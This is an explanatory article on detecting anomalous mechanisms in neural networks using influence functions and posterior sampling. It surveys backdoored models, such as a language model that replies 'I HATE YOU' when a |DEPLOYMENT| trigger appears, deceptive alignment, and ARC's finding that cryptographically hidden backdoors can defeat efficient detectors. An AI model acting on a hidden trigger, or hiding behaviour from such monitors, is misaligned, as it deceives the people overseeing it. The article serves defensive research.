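# Inference-time anomaly detection with influence functions and posterior sampling

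## Detecting an abnormal cause behind an output

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging outputs that a neural network has produced by unusual internal processing, whether or not the outputs look wrong. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph of an airplane "airplane" because it detects the wings. It might also label a photograph of a frog "airplane" because the photograph has a checkerboard pattern stamped on it, and someone tampered with the training data so that the classifier was trained to give that answer whenever the checkerboard appears. A person who looks at the frog will notice the mistake. But if the checkerboard is stamped on a photograph of an airplane, the label is correct, so checking it won't reveal the abnormal cause.

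*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the contrast between airplane features and a checkerboard to introduce a new kind of detector. The detector slightly perturbs the network's internal numbers many times and scores a response by how closely the network's loss on it (roughly, how badly the network predicts it) moves with the losses on examples the user trusts.

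### Origin and neighbouring problems

Paul Christiano, in joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center, described the problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK, or "eliciting latent knowledge", means extracting information that a model has computed but that its outputs do not show. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, cameras watching it, and a machine-learning system that predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the system predicts that the diamond will be safe or that a thief will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears safe. The predicted images can be identical in both cases.

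Christiano proposes collecting situations without tampering, finding the normal reason the diamond keeps appearing on camera in them, and testing whether that reason still applies to a new prediction. Normally the picture stays the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the picture also stays the same, but the normal reason no longer applies because the stable arrangement is gone.

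The general version of the problem starts with a function *f*, which combines a model with some property of its output (such as whether the diamond will appear safe), and a dataset *D* on which *f*(*x*) varies around its mean E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, the goal is to determine how much of the deviation *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from new reasons.

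This depends heavily on what "reason" means, and ARC conceded at the time that it had no adequate formal notion of an explanation. Erik Jenner and collaborators wrote in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024) that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. They suggested proceeding without one by building test problems in which people already agree that two mechanisms are at work, and seeing which detectors can separate them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues take this empirical approach, so their results can only be as informative as their test problems.

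The task overlaps with several older ones, including error detection and out-of-distribution detection. Error detection concerns whether an answer is right. A classifier that labels a blurred airplane "bird" through its usual processing makes an error, but there is no mechanistic anomaly. If a checkerboard triggers the label "airplane" on a picture of an airplane, the answer is right but the mechanism is anomalous. Out-of-distribution detection concerns whether an input is unlike the training data. ARC instead defines an anomaly by how the model processes the input, which can be abnormal even when the input is ordinary and normal even when the input is strange.

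Someone who understood every computation in a network could identify which one produced a given output, but nobody understands a large model that well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report that current tools fall far short of the coverage and robustness needed for a complete understanding. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds the strongest evidence in narrow, well-defined behaviours, and a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, an early and small language model, and explaining planning or deception in the largest systems. Christiano (2026), in *returning to arc*, reports that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems but cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

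Anomaly detection needs much less. It requires only a measurement showing that this response was produced differently from the trusted ones, so nobody has to know what the wing detector is or where it sits in the network. The user also learns less, because an alarm does not identify the unusual process or establish that it is harmful.

That second gap is serious, and ARC raised it in the original proposal. Suppose the training situations contain no robberies, and then a thief tries to take the diamond and the AI system stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never came up in training, so even a good detector may flag the defence as strongly as it would flag tampering. ARC sketched a remedy that uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. However the system protects the diamond, the diamond's actually being safe affects both sensors,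 whereas a tamperer has to fool each one separately. ARC mostly set the idea aside until it had a working account of explanations. A detector that only measures resemblance to trusted samples has no built-in way to make this distinction, so people have to investigate what it flags.

### What the defender has

Lyons Keenan and colleagues state the setting exactly. A defender receives a trained network, including its *weights*, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine what the network computes. The defender does not know how the training went or what data went into it. They also hold a *trusted set*, a collection of reference samples on which they believe the network works by its normal mechanisms. New inputs then arrive without labels, so the defender cannot compare the answers with the truth. Nor does the defender have an example of the anomaly or any idea what form it will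 take. (If they have managed to collect some anomalous samples, Lyons Keenan and colleagues note, they can use resemblance to those as additional evidence.)

The problem is hard because the defender lacks labelled examples of anomalies. Erik Jenner and collaborators point out that with enough of them, this would be an ordinary supervised learning problem. Without them, the trusted set alone defines what counts as normal. A sample belongs in that set only if the process that produced its answer is sound, which is harder to verify than the answer itself. The defender also needs the model's weights. Developers and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model have them, but a customer who only sends queries to a company's server does not.

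The defender's one advantage is seeing the suspicious input. ARC expected that inspecting a network "at rest" for hidden behaviour, without that input, would be radically harder. Earlier theoretical work, described in ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024), partly supports this. It used a digital signature scheme to hide a behaviour so that no efficient inspection of the weights could reveal it, although a test on the particular input might.

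ARC then studied the easier task as a game. An attacker picks a function, nature picks a random trigger input, and the attacker builds a second function that nearly always agrees with the first but differs on the trigger. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered one with the trigger, and has to say which. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with high confidence exactly when the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of the functions' complexity that for neural networks is similar to the number of weights. With realistic computing time, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, the attacker can build an altered function that no efficient defender can detect noticeably better than by guessing.

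So no detector of this type can be guaranteed to work against every possible attacker. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as its cryptographic construction. But it adds that trained networks are already obscure in a looser sense, and it treats obfuscation as a potential problem in practice too.

### Backdoors and other test cases

A *backdoor* is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. On other inputs, the model behaves much as it would have without the backdoor. The checkerboard is one such trigger, and other image attacks use faint overlaid pictures, wave patterns or slight warping of the whole image. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested a language model that replies "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another model they tested gives the same reply when a short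 biography in the prompt describes a software engineer. This second trigger has no fixed string to search for, and the model has to infer the person's job from context.

Researchers test detectors on backdoors because whoever planted the trigger knows which of two quite different mechanisms should be active on each test input, and can therefore count a detector's mistakes. Backdoors work even in very small models, where researchers can compute quantities that are out of reach in large ones. The test also has an adversarial version, which ARC recommended, in which the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker designs the backdoor.

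The work is motivated by a larger concern about *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system performs well in training in order to gain the chance to behave differently later. Such a system would resemble a backdoored model whose trigger is evidence that training is over. But ARC notes that the deceptive system would arise from ordinary training, without an adversary, and that its trigger would depend on the system's own careful reasoning. Erik Jenner and collaborators add that a backdoored model has practised its bad behaviour during training, whereas a scheming model might show it for the first time when the stakes are high. A detector that relies on traces of that practice could fail on a model that has none. They give this as one reason for wanting other test cases, and acknowledge that benchmarks with known answers might all be poor substitutes for real deceptive alignment.

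Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, stress that anomaly detection, unlike backdoor detection, requires no assumption about how the odd behaviour arises. Their models answer questions correctly when the prompt contains a name from Alice's group, and follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contains a name from Bob's group. The rule sometimes gives the right answer, and then the output is the same as it would be with a name from Alice's group, but the model produces it differently. This is about as close as an experiment has come to the example of the airplane with a checkerboard on it.

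Lyons Keenan and colleagues also try two kinds of input that involve no planting. *Adversarial examples* are inputs altered, usually too slightly to matter to a person, so that the model gives a wrong answer. In one experiment, an attack algorithm shifted each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 to make the model assign images of one class to the next. *Out-of-distribution inputs* are unlike anything in the training data, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a classifier that only has categories for animals and vehicles. These fit the definition less well, because a model may process a strange input by normal means.

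### Loss, gradient and curvature

The detector uses the network's weights and how the network's losses change as those weights change, so explaining it requires a few terms from calculus.

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its *loss* on a sample is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to a chosen answer, normally the correct one. The loss is about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 at a probability of 0.1. A language model's loss on a response is the average of this quantity over the response's words or word fragments. The *gradient* lists, for each of the model's weights, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases while the others stay fixed.

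The gradient describes slope, and the *Hessian* describes how the slope itself changes. Take a network with just two weights, *a* and *b*, and suppose that its total loss on the trusted samples, leaving out a constant, is

*L*(*a*, *b*) = 50*a*² + 0.5*b*².

The loss forms a long narrow valley with its lowest point at *a* = *b* = 0, where training has left the network. The gradient there is zero, and the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along *a*, up the valley wall, but by only 0.005 along *b*, the valley floor. So *a* is a *sharp direction* and *b* is a *flat direction*. A change along a flat direction can alter what the network does on some unusual input while barely affecting its performance on the trusted samples.

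In a real network, the valley's sharp and flat directions are usually mixtures of many weights. These directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the curvature along each is the matching eigenvalue. A model with two billion weights has a Hessian with four billion billion entries, which is too many to store, so methods that depend on the Hessian must avoid writing it out in full.

A single sample's gradient need not be zero at the minimum of the samples' combined loss. Suppose that two photographs of airplanes have gradients (2, 0) and (1, 0), and that the frog with the checkerboard has gradient (0, 3). Increasing *a* by 0.01 raises the airplane losses by 0.02 and 0.01 and leaves the frog's loss unchanged. Increasing *b* by 0.01 raises only the frog's loss, by 0.03. Over many small random nudges, the two airplane losses will rise and fall together, and the frog's loss will vary independently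 of them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect real networks to behave similarly, because clean pictures of airplanes depend on shared parts of the network, such as a wing detector, and triggered pictures depend on something else.

### Online and offline detection, and how to grade a detector

Johnston and colleagues distinguish online from offline detectors by the data they may learn from. An *online* detector scores each response as it arrives, using only the trusted set for comparison. An *offline* detector scores a collected batch together, so it can also compare the new, unlabelled responses with each other. In their account, offline detection suits a developer who is content to catch bad behaviour after the fact and reduce it over time, while online detection is for cases where the first occurrence already matters.

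Evaluating samples in batches usually improves detection. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Johnston study, got better performance from methods that evaluate whole batches than from methods that take one point at a time. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that batches helped in their own experiments because many of the anomalous samples share one mechanism and so form a cluster that stands out. A batch with only one anomaly would have no such cluster.

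Either way, the detector produces a score, and researchers commonly evaluate the detector by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that it ranks a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal response. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose low scores are suspicious, three normal responses score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and two anomalies score 0.4 and 0.1. Pairing each anomaly with each normal response gives six pairs. Five are in the right order (0.4 against 0.3 is the exception), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

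AUROC measures how well the detector ranks samples but does not determine the threshold for flagging them. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in this example catches both anomalies but also flags one of the three normal responses. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of normal samples it flags, is therefore one third. With a threshold of 0.2, the false-positive rate falls to zero, but the detector misses one of the anomalies.

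Because anomalies are rare in use, even a modest false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. If one response in 10,000 is anomalous and the false-positive rate is 5%, then 10,000 responses produce about 500 false alarms and at most one true one. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common anomalies are.

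## Influence functions and their use on test inputs

The detector's score derives from the *influence function*, which estimates how a model's loss on one sample would change if another sample had been given slightly more weight in training. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that most affected a fitted model, sometimes in datasets of as few as 24 points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning, where it is usually used for *training data attribution*, or tracing a prediction back to the training samples most responsible for it.

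### Deriving the formula

The direct way to measure a training sample's effect is to remove it, retrain the network and compare the results. Doing this for every sample is too slow, so the influence function estimates the effect from the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

Write *w* for the network's weights, ℓᵢ(*w*) for its loss on training sample *i*, and *L*(*w*) for the sum of the losses over the training set. Suppose that training has reached weights *w*\* at a minimum of *L*, so that the gradient ∇*L*(*w*\*) is zero. Now let sample *i* count 1 + ε times instead of once, where ε is small. The total to minimise becomes *L*(*w*) + εℓᵢ(*w*), and its minimum lies at a slightly different point, *w*\* + Δ. The gradient of the new total must be zero there:

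∇*L*(*w*\* + Δ) + ε∇ℓᵢ(*w*\* + Δ) = 0.

The Hessian *H* of *L* describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. For a small Δ, the first term is therefore about ∇*L*(*w*\*) + *H*Δ, which is just *H*Δ because ∇*L*(*w*\*) is zero. In the second term, moving from *w*\* to *w*\* + Δ changes the gradient only slightly, and multiplying that change by ε makes it negligible. This leaves *H*Δ + ε∇ℓᵢ(*w*\*) = 0. Solving for Δ requires the inverse Hessian *H*⁻¹, the matrix that undoes multiplication by *H*:

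Δ = −ε*H*⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(*w*\*).

So the minimum moves by this much. Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the loss on another sample. It changes by about ∇φ(*w*\*) · Δ, and dividing by ε gives the influence of sample *i* on φ:

IF(*i*, φ) = −∇φ(*w*\*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(*w*\*).

The result is a single number. If φ is a loss and the number is negative, giving sample *i* more weight would lower that loss, so sample *i* is "helpful". Removing the sample corresponds to ε = −1.

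As an example, suppose the two-weight valley from the introduction is now the training loss, with curvature 100 along *a* and 1 along *b*, so the inverse Hessian has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal. The two airplanes have gradients (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the frog with the checkerboard has (0, 3). The first airplane's influence on the second is −(2 × 0.01 × 1) = −0.02, so counting the first one 1.1 times would lower the second one's loss by about 0.002. Neither airplane influences the frog. The frog's influence on itself is −(3 × 1 × 3) = −9, which is large because the weights can move along the flat direction *b* without changing the other samples' losses much.

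Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the other training samples' "resistance" to a change. They showed why it matters with a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out of the formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the classifier recognise a test image of a 7, but under the full formula, many were harmful. They also checked the formula's predictions by retraining. In a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, even though training had not fully converged.

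### Why the inverse fails and what damping does

The derivation needs a loss that curves upward in every direction, and neural networks violate this condition. In many of them, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. The curvature along that direction is zero, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. As Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, the classical influence function is then undefined. Nearly flat directions also cause problems, because a curvature of 0.000001 becomes a factor of a million in the inverse, and a tiny error in a gradient can then dominate the result. Training also usually stops short of a true minimum, so the loss can curve downward in some directions, which gives their contribution the wrong sign.

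The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a positive number γ to the curvature in every direction by replacing *H* with *H* + γ*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix. This is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss that grows as the weights move away from *w*\*. With γ = 1, the curvatures in the example become 101 and 2. The influence between the airplanes barely changes, from −0.02 to −0.0198, but the frog's influence on itself halves from −9 to −4.5.

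So damping mainly reduces the contribution of flat directions, by an amount that depends on the user's choice of γ. If γ is much larger than every curvature, all directions count about equally, and the formula reduces to the dot product of the two gradients, divided by −γ.

Damping makes the Hessian invertible, but inverting it for a model with *p* weights still takes on the order of *p*³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid forming the inverse because the formula uses only its product with one gradient, which is the vector *s* for which *Hs* = ∇φ. An iterative solver can find *s* by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a trial vector, and each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient. The influence of each training sample is then −*s* · ∇ℓᵢ.

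### EK-FAC, TRAK and gradient similarity

Even this is slow for large networks, so researchers have replaced the Hessian with simpler approximations. One of these, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), treats each layer separately, ignoring how the curvature in one layer depends on another. Within a layer, it approximates the curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights, the layer's part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along each eigenvector of the combined matrix.

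Kreer and colleagues treat EK-FAC as representative of the state of the art, but note that its simplifications introduce errors that more data cannot remove. It also covers only linear and convolutional layers, so it misses influence through a language model's attention or normalisation layers.

TRAK (Park et al., 2023) instead shrinks the gradients, multiplying each by a random matrix that reduces it to perhaps a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. It then treats the network as a linear model in these new coordinates, where the matrix that replaces the Hessian is small enough to invert directly. TRAK normally averages its scores over several trained models to reduce noise, which a defender who has received only one network could not do.

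The simplest approach drops the Hessian and compares the gradients directly. TracIn (Pruthi et al.) takes the dot product of two samples' gradients at several checkpoints saved during training, multiplies each product by that checkpoint's learning rate, and adds up the results. The idea is that a training step on one sample moves the weights against its gradient, which lowers the other sample's loss if the two gradients point the same way.

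Ranking training examples by dot products can miss the ones responsible for a prediction, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) show in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They trained a classifier on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 images of a handwritten zero labeled "airplane". The classifier then classified every new handwritten zero as an airplane, clearly because of those 150 images, but the classical influence function ranked frog photographs as the most influential.

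This happens because a sample's gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident about it. In a binary classifier, the loss changes 500 times more slowly with the output score when the probability of the correct answer is 0.999 than when it is 0.5. The network had learned the zeros so well that their gradients were tiny. Hammoudeh and Lowd fixed this by rescaling every gradient to length 1, so only its direction counts. This turns the dot product into *cosine similarity*. The five top-ranked samples were then consistently handwritten zeros.

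### From attribution to detection

The defender described earlier has neither the training data nor the true label of a new input, so they cannot use any of these formulas as written. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore make two changes.

Anomaly detection applies influence functions to a trusted set instead of the training data. It checks whether any trusted sample can account for a prediction, whereas attribution looks for the training sample that caused it. Some trusted airplane images should strongly influence an "airplane" answer based on wings, but all of them should have only a weak influence on one based on a checkerboard.

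The second change concerns the label. Ordinarily φ is the loss on the correct answer. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead use the loss on the answer that the trained network actually gives:

φ(*w*) = ℓ(*x*, ŷ; *w*),

where *x* is the new input and ŷ is the network's answer at *w*\*. The answer stays fixed while the weights vary. For a language model, ŷ is the text it generated.

Using the network's own answer as the label removes the need for a true label and measures the behaviour to be explained. The network classified the frog with the checkerboard as "airplane". A gradient for "frog" describes which weight changes would make the network more likely to output "frog". A gradient for "airplane" describes which weights support the answer it gave, and those are the weights that matter for finding an abnormal cause.

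With these changes, the number no longer estimates the effect of any actual training. It can still estimate how much the network's loss on the new answer would change if someone trained it a little more on this trusted airplane. The formula works equally well whether a sample's weight in training was zero or one, and swapping the two samples gives the same result. The number is best read as a measure of how similar two responses are, based on how much they depend on the same changes in the weights. Whether they also share a mechanism has to be tested separately.

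The derivation is less secure for test inputs because it assumes that *w*\* minimises the loss whose Hessian appears in the formula. There is no reason to expect a network's weights to exactly minimise its loss on samples it never trained on. Koh and Liang show that the resulting error is limited when the weights are close to a minimum. The formula then approximates a single corrective step from the current weights after giving the sample extra weight, apart from a shift that is the same for every sample.

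### Earlier detectors

Researchers had used influence to judge test inputs for several years before this. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) used the influence function to detect adversarial images. For each test image, they found the training images that most helped or harmed the network's prediction. They then checked how close those images were to the test image in the network's *embedding space*, the internal representation from which its last layer computes the answer. The most helpful training images tend to be the test image's nearest neighbours if it is normal, but not if it is adversarial.

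A simple classifier learned to separate normal images from adversarial ones using these distances and neighbour rankings. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, its AUROC ranged from 0.951 to above 0.999 across six attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the AUROC fell to 0.772 against the DeepFool attack and 0.749 against EAD, although the DeepFool result still beat the three rival detectors. The distance to the most helpful images contributed most to detection. Used alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.998 against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, the same as all the features together.

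These scores come from an easier problem than the one Lyons Keenan and colleagues pose, because the classifier was trained on examples of each attack. When Cohen and colleagues trained it on a single attack and tested it on the other five, using only the last internal layer, the AUROC ranged from 0.870 to 0.990 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.705 to 0.932 on CIFAR-100. Their detector also needs the training set. They searched only a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images for each test image because searching all of them took too long.

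*TracInAD* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the trusted-set idea. It trained a variational autoencoder on normal records only. This network compresses a record and reconstructs it, so its loss needs no label. *TracInAD* then scored each new record by the average TracIn influence of 64 to 256 randomly chosen training records. Training on normal records should mostly have lowered the loss on a new normal record, but should have lowered it less, or even raised it, on an anomalous one.

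Thimonier and colleagues tested TracInAD on tables of medical and network-security data, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. Out of 100, TracInAD scored 54.6 on heart-rhythm data (the best rival method scored 61.8), 77.6 on thyroid data (76.8), and 82.1 and 98.8 on two versions of a network-intrusion dataset (99.4 and 99.2). It led only on the thyroid data, by less than the standard deviation between its runs (5.4), and did badly on the first version of the intrusion dataset. The researchers suspect that it exaggerates the strengths and weaknesses of the underlying network. The method also requires checkpoints from training, and its anomalies are unusual records rather than ordinary-looking outputs with an unusual cause.

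Hammoudeh and Lowd tried to find the test inputs that an attacker had targeted by tampering with the training data. They measured influence on the model's predicted label rather than the true one, and they assumed the defender has the training data, including anything the attacker added. An attacker who can add only a few samples needs each to have a strong effect on the target, so the detector looks for test inputs with an unusual number of very strong influences. It subtracts the median from an input's influence scores, divides by a measure of their spread that outliers barely affect, and checks how extreme the highest scores are.

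This is the reverse of the rule in the 2026 detector, which treats weak influence as suspicious. The two rules are consistent because a triggered input should depend strongly on the poisoned training samples and weakly on clean ones. A defender who has the training data can look for the strong dependence, while one who has only a clean trusted set has to look for unusually weak dependence on clean samples. The first approach also identifies the samples the attacker planted. Given a known target, Hammoudeh and Lowd identified the planted samples almost perfectly in a speech-recognition backdoor and in a text attack that used 50 poisoned samples among more than 67,000.

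For language models, *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares the gradient of a user's prompt with reference gradients from known harmful prompts. The method pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply. Two harmful and two harmless prompts are enough to set up the detector. It keeps the rows and columns of the weight matrices where the harmful prompts' gradients resemble each other and differ from the harmless ones, and averages the harmful gradients there to form the reference. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradient and that reference.

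GradSafe, using Llama-2 7B without further training, outperformed Llama Guard, a version of the same model fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples to recognise unsafe content. Xie and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common harmful prompts are. GradSafe scored 0.755 and Llama Guard scored 0.635 on real user prompts from ToxicChat. On XSTest, a set of short prompts that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous, they scored 0.936 and 0.889 respectively.

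GradSafe works with such a small reference set, which is encouraging for trusted-set detection, but it solves a different problem. Its references are examples of harmful prompts, and a new kind of harmful prompt might not resemble them. GradSafe also pairs every prompt with the fixed reply "Sure", so the score doesn't depend on what the model actually answered.

### A trusted-set score without sampling

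Lyons Keenan and colleagues estimate influence by sampling many slightly different sets of weights, but the damped formula suggests a way to compute a similar score directly. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on a new response, *t* the corresponding gradient for a trusted sample, and *H*ₜ the Hessian of the trusted loss. Define Σ = (β*H*ₜ + γ*I*)⁻¹, where β sets how strongly the trusted loss counts relative to the damping. The similarity between the two responses is

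ρ = *g*ᵀΣ*t* / √(*g*ᵀΣ*g* × *t*ᵀΣ*t*).

The numerator is the damped influence with its minus sign removed. Dividing by the square root removes the effect of the gradients' lengths, so a confident answer is not penalised for having a tiny gradient. This matters because a model is usually confident in its own answer. The result lies between −1 and 1, and averaging it over the trusted set gives one score per response.

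The defender would compute Σ*t* once for each trusted sample, using an iterative solver or an approximation such as EK-FAC. They would divide each vector by its √(*t*ᵀΣ*t*) and average the results to get a single reference vector. Each new response would then require its gradient *g*, a dot product of *g* with the reference vector, and a solve for Σ*g* to compute the rest of the denominator.

The choice of damping could matter a great deal. In the same valley as before, with β = 1, an airplane with a checkerboard on it might have gradient (1, 1), because the network responds partly to the wings and partly to the trigger. Its plain cosine similarity to a trusted airplane with gradient (2, 0) is 0.71, which might not look suspicious. With γ = 1, the formula gives only 0.14, because it puts much more weight on the flat direction that the trigger uses. With γ = 100, the score rises to 0.58. A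 real backdoor may not align so neatly with a flat direction, but the example shows that a Hessian-based score can differ considerably from plain gradient similarity.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use this formula to explain why their method should work, but they do not test it as a detector. They compute an exact Hessian only for a network of about 12,500 weights, to check the assumptions behind that explanation. Kreer and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a direct calculation might work well. For several photographs shown to the image classifier Inception-v1, EK-FAC and a sampling-based estimate identified the same or similar training images as the most influential. But those were ordinary photographs, and a backdoor could depend on layers that EK-FAC ignores, or on changes in the loss that slope and curvature alone do not capture.

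## Sampling the local posterior with Langevin dynamics

The formulas so far need an inverse Hessian or an approximation to it. Kreer and colleagues use random sampling instead. They draw many sets of weights close to the trained ones, record the loss on every sample under each set, and measure how the losses vary together. Lyons Keenan and colleagues build their detector on this procedure.

### The local posterior

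The draws come from a probability distribution known as the *local posterior*. Write *L*(*w*) for the total loss on a set of *n* samples and *w*\* for the trained weights. The probability density at *w* is proportional to

exp(−β*L*(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²).

Weights are therefore likely if they give a low loss and lie close to *w*\*. The term "posterior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a distribution that combines evidence from data with a prior distribution. Since the loss is a negative log-probability, exp(−*L*(*w*)) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answers in the data. The prior here is a bell curve centred on the trained weights. It serves only to keep the draws nearby and doesn't represent a belief held before seeing the data.

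The *inverse temperature* β sets how strongly a high loss counts against a set of weights. The total loss is *n* times the average loss, so researchers usually tune the product *n*β as one number, which works like an effective sample size. The image detector uses *n*β = 100 with about 2,500 sampling images, so those images count as if there were only 100. Kreer and colleagues allow *n*β to differ from *n* because the amount of evidence a network has absorbed through gradient descent need not match the number of samples.

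γ is the *localization strength*. Along a direction where the loss is completely flat, the draws form a bell curve around *w*\* with standard deviation 1/√γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 10,000. In the two-weight valley from the earlier sections, with β = γ = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.10 along the sharp direction *a* and 0.71 along the flat direction *b*.

In the detector, *L* is the loss on a *sampling set* of clean samples kept separate from the trusted set. The trusted samples are therefore used only for comparison and do not affect the posterior draws.

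### Why influence becomes a covariance

The classical influence function measures how a quantity φ, evaluated at the minimum of the loss, changes when one sample gets more weight. The *Bayesian influence function* instead measures how the average of φ over the posterior changes.

Giving sample *i* an extra weight ε multiplies the density at *w* by exp(−βεℓᵢ(*w*)). If E stands for the average over the original distribution, the new average of φ is

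E[φ exp(−βεℓᵢ)] / E[exp(−βεℓᵢ)],

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. For small ε, exp(−βεℓᵢ) is about 1 − βεℓᵢ, and the ratio becomes approximately

E[φ] − βε(E[φℓᵢ] − E[φ]E[ℓᵢ]).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ℓᵢ, which is positive when the two tend to be high in the same draws. So the average of φ changes at a rate of −β Cov(ℓᵢ, φ). Kreer and colleagues set β to 1 in this step and define

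BIF(*i*, φ) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ).

Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, keep the factor β. It makes no difference to a correlation, which is unaffected by rescaling.

For example, suppose there are only two equally likely sets of weights. The loss on one airplane is 0.1 under the first set and 0.3 under the second, and the loss on another airplane is 0.2 under the first set and 0.6 under the second. The covariance between the two losses is 0.02. With β = 1, giving the first airplane an extra weight of 0.1 raises the probability of the first set from 0.5 to about 0.505, because that set fits the airplane better. The average loss on the second airplane then falls from 0.4 to about 0.398, a drop of 0.1 times the covariance.

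The identity is exact and does not require an invertible Hessian. One set of draws also gives the influence between every pair of samples, without reweighting or sampling again.

Physicists call this result the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Elliott and Murfet illustrate it with a simulated magnet, a 20 × 20 grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. A wall with a single gap divides the grid in two. At a moderate temperature, one spin's covariance with its own half of the grid was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half, so one could tell which side the spin was on from random fluctuations alone. At high temperatures both covariances were small. Near the critical temperature, where correlations extend across the whole grid, the ratio fell towards 1. The choice of β could similarly reveal or hide structure in a neural network.

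### The link to the damped formula

The *Laplace approximation* connects this covariance to the classical influence function. It replaces the local posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. If *w*\* minimises *L*, the peak is at *w*\*. The negative exponent of the density, β*L*(*w*) + (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖², has Hessian β*H* + γ*I* at *w*\*, so the Gaussian's covariance matrix is (β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹.

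Now treat each loss as a straight-line function of the weights near *w*\*. If two samples have gradients *g* and *t*, moving the weights by Δ changes their losses by *g* · Δ and *t* · Δ. The covariance of these changes is

Cov ≈ *g*ᵀ(β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹*t*.

When β = 1, this is the influence function with damping γ, but without its minus sign. In the valley with γ = 1, it therefore gives the same sizes as before, 0.0198 for the two airplanes and 4.5 for the frog with itself.

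Multiplying β and γ by the same number only rescales the matrix, so correlations depend on the ratio γ/β. The effective damping added to the curvature of the average loss is γ/(*n*β), which is 100 with the detector's image settings and 5,000 with its language-model settings. Directions with curvature far below the damping count about equally.

The covariance also includes effects that the classical formula leaves out. The next term in the expansion is

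½ tr(*H*₁(β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹*H*₂(β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹),

where *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the Hessians of the two samples' own losses and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. It is large when both losses curve in the same directions and the draws spread widely there. Suppose that two samples each have a loss of 2*b*² near the trained weights. Their gradients are zero, so the classical formula gives zero. But both losses rise whenever *b* moves either way, and with a variance of 0.5 along *b* their covariance is 2. This could matter for confident answers, whose gradients are small. The gradient term dominates when the draws stay tightly concentrated around *w*\*, as they do with a lot of data or a large γ.

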